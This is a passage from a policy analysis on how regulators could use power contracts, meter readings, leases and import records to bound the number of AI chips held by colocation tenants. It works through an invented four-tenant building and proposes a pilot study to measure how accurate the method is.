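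The bigger problem is that chips don't always run at full power. If a tenant's H100 servers average 80% of their maximum, each chip uses only 1.02 kW, and the same electricity can supply a quarter more chips. Idle chips use much less, and chips that are switched off use nothing. A meter reading therefore gives an upper limit on the number of chips running at full power, but the cage may hold more.

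Contracted capacity is a safer guide to the number of chips installed, because a careful tenant reserves enough power to run all its servers at full power. But it isn't a strict limit either, since owners can cap their chips' power use, which slows them somewhat. If a tenant limited each eight-chip server to 6 kW, it could run about 1,330 H100s on 1 MW instead of 784.

### A building with four tenants

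In an invented example, a colocation building has 10 MW of IT capacity and four tenants. A bank and a content network, which stores copies of videos and web pages close to viewers, have each reserved 1 MW. A GPU cloud has reserved 5 MW, and an unknown shell company has reserved 3 MW. The shell company draws 2.4 MW, and the other three draw all the power they have reserved.

The power company has information only about the building as a whole. Its contract is for 13 MW, including cooling, which is consistent with anything from zero to about 7,840 H100s. The operator's records divide that power as follows.

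| Tenant | IT load | Most H100s at full power |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 MW | 784 |
| Content network | 1 MW | 784 |
| GPU cloud | 5 MW | 3,920 |
| Shell company | 2.4 MW | 1,880 |

The records are most useful for checking the GPU cloud, because it says it has AI chips and the regulator can compare the number it declares with its power use. If it declares 3,600 H100s, they account for up to 4.6 MW of its 5 MW, and storage and network equipment could easily use the rest. If it declares only 2,000, they account for at most 2.55 MW. The other 2.45 MW could power about 1,920 more H100s, and the GPU cloud should be able to explain what is using it.

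The records so far are consistent with the shell company running about 1,880 H100s at full power or none, because a room full of ordinary servers could also draw 2.4 MW.

#### Adding the lease

Suppose the shell company's lease gives it 60 racks with up to 45 kW each and 60 more with up to 5 kW each, which adds up to the 3 MW it reserved. The 45 kW racks probably hold AI chips or other dense computing hardware. An H100 server at full power would overload a 5 kW rack, so the other 60 racks probably don't hold H100 servers.

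The operator's meters show that the dense racks draw 2.2 MW and the others 0.2 MW. That lowers the maximum number of H100s that could be running at full power to about 1,725. The lease also provides a limit that doesn't depend on how hard the chips are working. A 45 kW rack can supply four H100 servers at full power, so the 60 dense racks can supply 240 servers, or 1,920 chips.

The lease makes it more likely that the shell company has AI chips, but doesn't prove it. If the company ticked "none" on its declaration, the regulator would have a reason to inspect this cage before inspecting another tenant's 5 kW racks.

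#### Adding an import record

Next, the regulator finds an import record for 200 H100 servers that the shell company bought, with this building as the delivery address. (Customs forms would need the extra address field to show this.) The servers contain 1,600 chips and would use 2.04 MW at full power. That is close to the 2.2 MW that the dense racks draw, and leaves 0.16 MW for other equipment.

| Records the regulator has | Fewest H100s | Most H100s at full power |
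|---|---|---|
| Power company's contract for the building | 0 | 7,840 |
| Shell company's contracted capacity | 0 | 2,350 |
| Submeter reading | 0 | 1,880 |
| Lease terms and readings for the dense racks | 0 | 1,725 |
| Import record for 200 servers | 1,600, if none have left | 1,725 |

If the servers run below full power, the highest figure in the last row rises to 1,920, the number the dense racks can supply. A range of 1,600 to 1,920 shows that a declaration of "none", or of 800, is almost certainly false. A declaration of 1,600 could still be incomplete, because the tenant could have bought another 100 chips from a reseller.

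The lower figure holds only if the servers stayed in the building. If the shell company had moved half of them to another city and filled the space with different machines, the power reading might look the same. The operator's delivery records could help detect the swap, but someone may still have to open the cage and count the servers.

A mismatch between the records can be just as informative. If the import record had covered only 100 servers, their 800 chips would account for at most 1.02 MW of the 2.2 MW. The remaining 1.18 MW could power about 925 more H100s obtained from another source, or something harmless. The regulator could ask what uses that power before sending anyone to the building.

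#### An operator that helps the tenant

The example assumes that the operator reports its figures honestly. The four tenants draw 9.4 MW, and the whole building might draw 12.2 MW, a PUE of 1.30. If the operator wanted to hide 0.5 MW of the shell company's use, enough for almost 400 H100s, it could record that electricity as cooling. The PUE would then appear to be 1.37, which is unremarkable. A regulator might notice the change by comparing the PUE with the building's past figures, but only if it had records from before the cheating began.

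#### Sixteen chips in the bank's cage

Now suppose the bank has put two H100 servers (16 chips) among its ordinary machines. They draw about 20 kW, or 2% of the bank's load. The submeter is accurate enough to register an extra 20 kW, but the operator could not tell it from the extra load of a busy afternoon or a few racks of new database servers.

Nothing else in the records would stand out either. The bank is a well-known company that leased ordinary racks, and it might have bought the two servers from a local reseller. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers clusters of more than 16 H100s, so one more server would make the bank's cage a covered site. Leases and power bills can't be used to check a declaration against a threshold that low when the tenant also has 1 MW of other computers. They become useful when the chips would account for a large part of a tenant's electricity.

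### Newer and older chips

The shell company may not have H100s, and the same 2.4 MW would run a different number of other chips. The table's last column converts each number of chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power, using Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit calculations.

| Chip and system | Power per chip | Most chips on 2.4 MW | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, eight-chip server | 0.81 kW | 2,950 | 930 |
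| H100, eight-chip server | 1.275 kW | 1,880 | 1,880 |
| B200, eight-chip server | 1.75 kW | 1,370 | 3,100 |
| GB200 NVL72, full rack | 1.67 kW | 1,440 | 3,600 |

B200s need more power each than H100s, so fewer fit within the power limit, but each does far more computing. A regulator that assumed the chips were H100s when they were B200s would overestimate their number by more than a third and underestimate their total computing power by about 40%. If the regulator doesn't know the model, it should use the least power-hungry declarable chip to estimate the maximum number of chips, and the most efficient one to estimate their maximum computing power.

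A lease can help identify the model. The NVL72 needs about 120 kW a rack, so it couldn't run in the shell company's 45 kW racks, which would rule out the last row of the table. An import record that named the model would identify the servers it covered.

Newer chips make little difference for the bank. Sixteen B200s would draw about 28 kW, less than 3% of its load, though they would do as much computing as about 36 H100s.

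### What else could draw the power

Cryptocurrency mining is the most obvious source of false alarms, because miners also fill buildings with specialised chips. Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota* reports that the first facility on the landlord's Ellendale campus was a 180 MW building for mining hardware. Its power supply would be enough for about 141,000 H100s.

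Cryptocurrency mining is common enough to overwhelm a search for AI hardware based only on electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. At 1.275 kW per H100, a search that mistook all of that capacity for AI hardware would count about 8 million H100s that don't exist. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that telephone exchanges, some factories and large hospitals also use a lot of power around the clock.

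Those other users are mostly a problem for someone searching from outside. In a colocation building, the regulator already knows that the load comes from computers, and the lease can often rule out cryptocurrency mining. Miners can usually tolerate a power cut, so they have little reason to pay for the backup generators and batteries that colocation buildings normally include in the price. But a mining site can convert to AI without asking for more electricity, so the regulator would have to check occasionally that a building listed as a mining site was still used for mining.

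Scientific computing is harder to separate from AI. A weather centre or a drug company may want the same dense racks, heavy cooling and steady power as an AI developer. Flagging such a customer is a false alarm only if its machines use ordinary processors or chips that the agreement doesn't cover.

The simplest response to an alarm is to ask the tenant for purchase records and ask to make a short visit. An honest drug company could clear itself in a day, but if a regulator had to check hundreds of tenants this way to find one cheat, the tenants would soon object.

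### A pilot to measure the error

The four-tenant example shows how the method works but not how accurate it would be in practice. A pilot could measure this with the test proposed for operators' staff, including its hidden chips and final count, but using analysts who see only records. It would need perhaps 100 tenants, including banks, GPU clouds, cryptocurrency miners and research centres.

The analysts would first get each tenant's contracted capacity and write down a minimum, a maximum and a best guess for the number of chips the tenant has. They would revise these figures after seeing the submeter readings, then the lease, and finally the import and purchase records. Inspectors would count the chips on the day of the last meter reading.

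The pilot should report how often the real number fell within the analysts' range and how wide that range was, since a range of zero to 10,000 is nearly always right but useless to the regulator. It should also report how many tenants without AI chips the analysts would have flagged for inspection. If the range was right for all 100 tenants, we could be about 95% confident that it would be wrong for fewer than 3% of similar tenants.

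The pilot's most valuable measurement might be how much power AI servers use in practice. If H100 servers in colocation buildings typically drew 60% of their maximum power, the shell company's 2.4 MW could supply more than 3,100 chips instead of 1,880. Researchers could publish average figures for each type of server without identifying any tenant.

The EIA survey could supply some of this at little extra cost. If the agency added a question about the number and model of AI chips at each site, it could publish typical power use per chip and how much it varies, while keeping every answer confidential. The public can suggest this question in comments on the survey until late January 2027.
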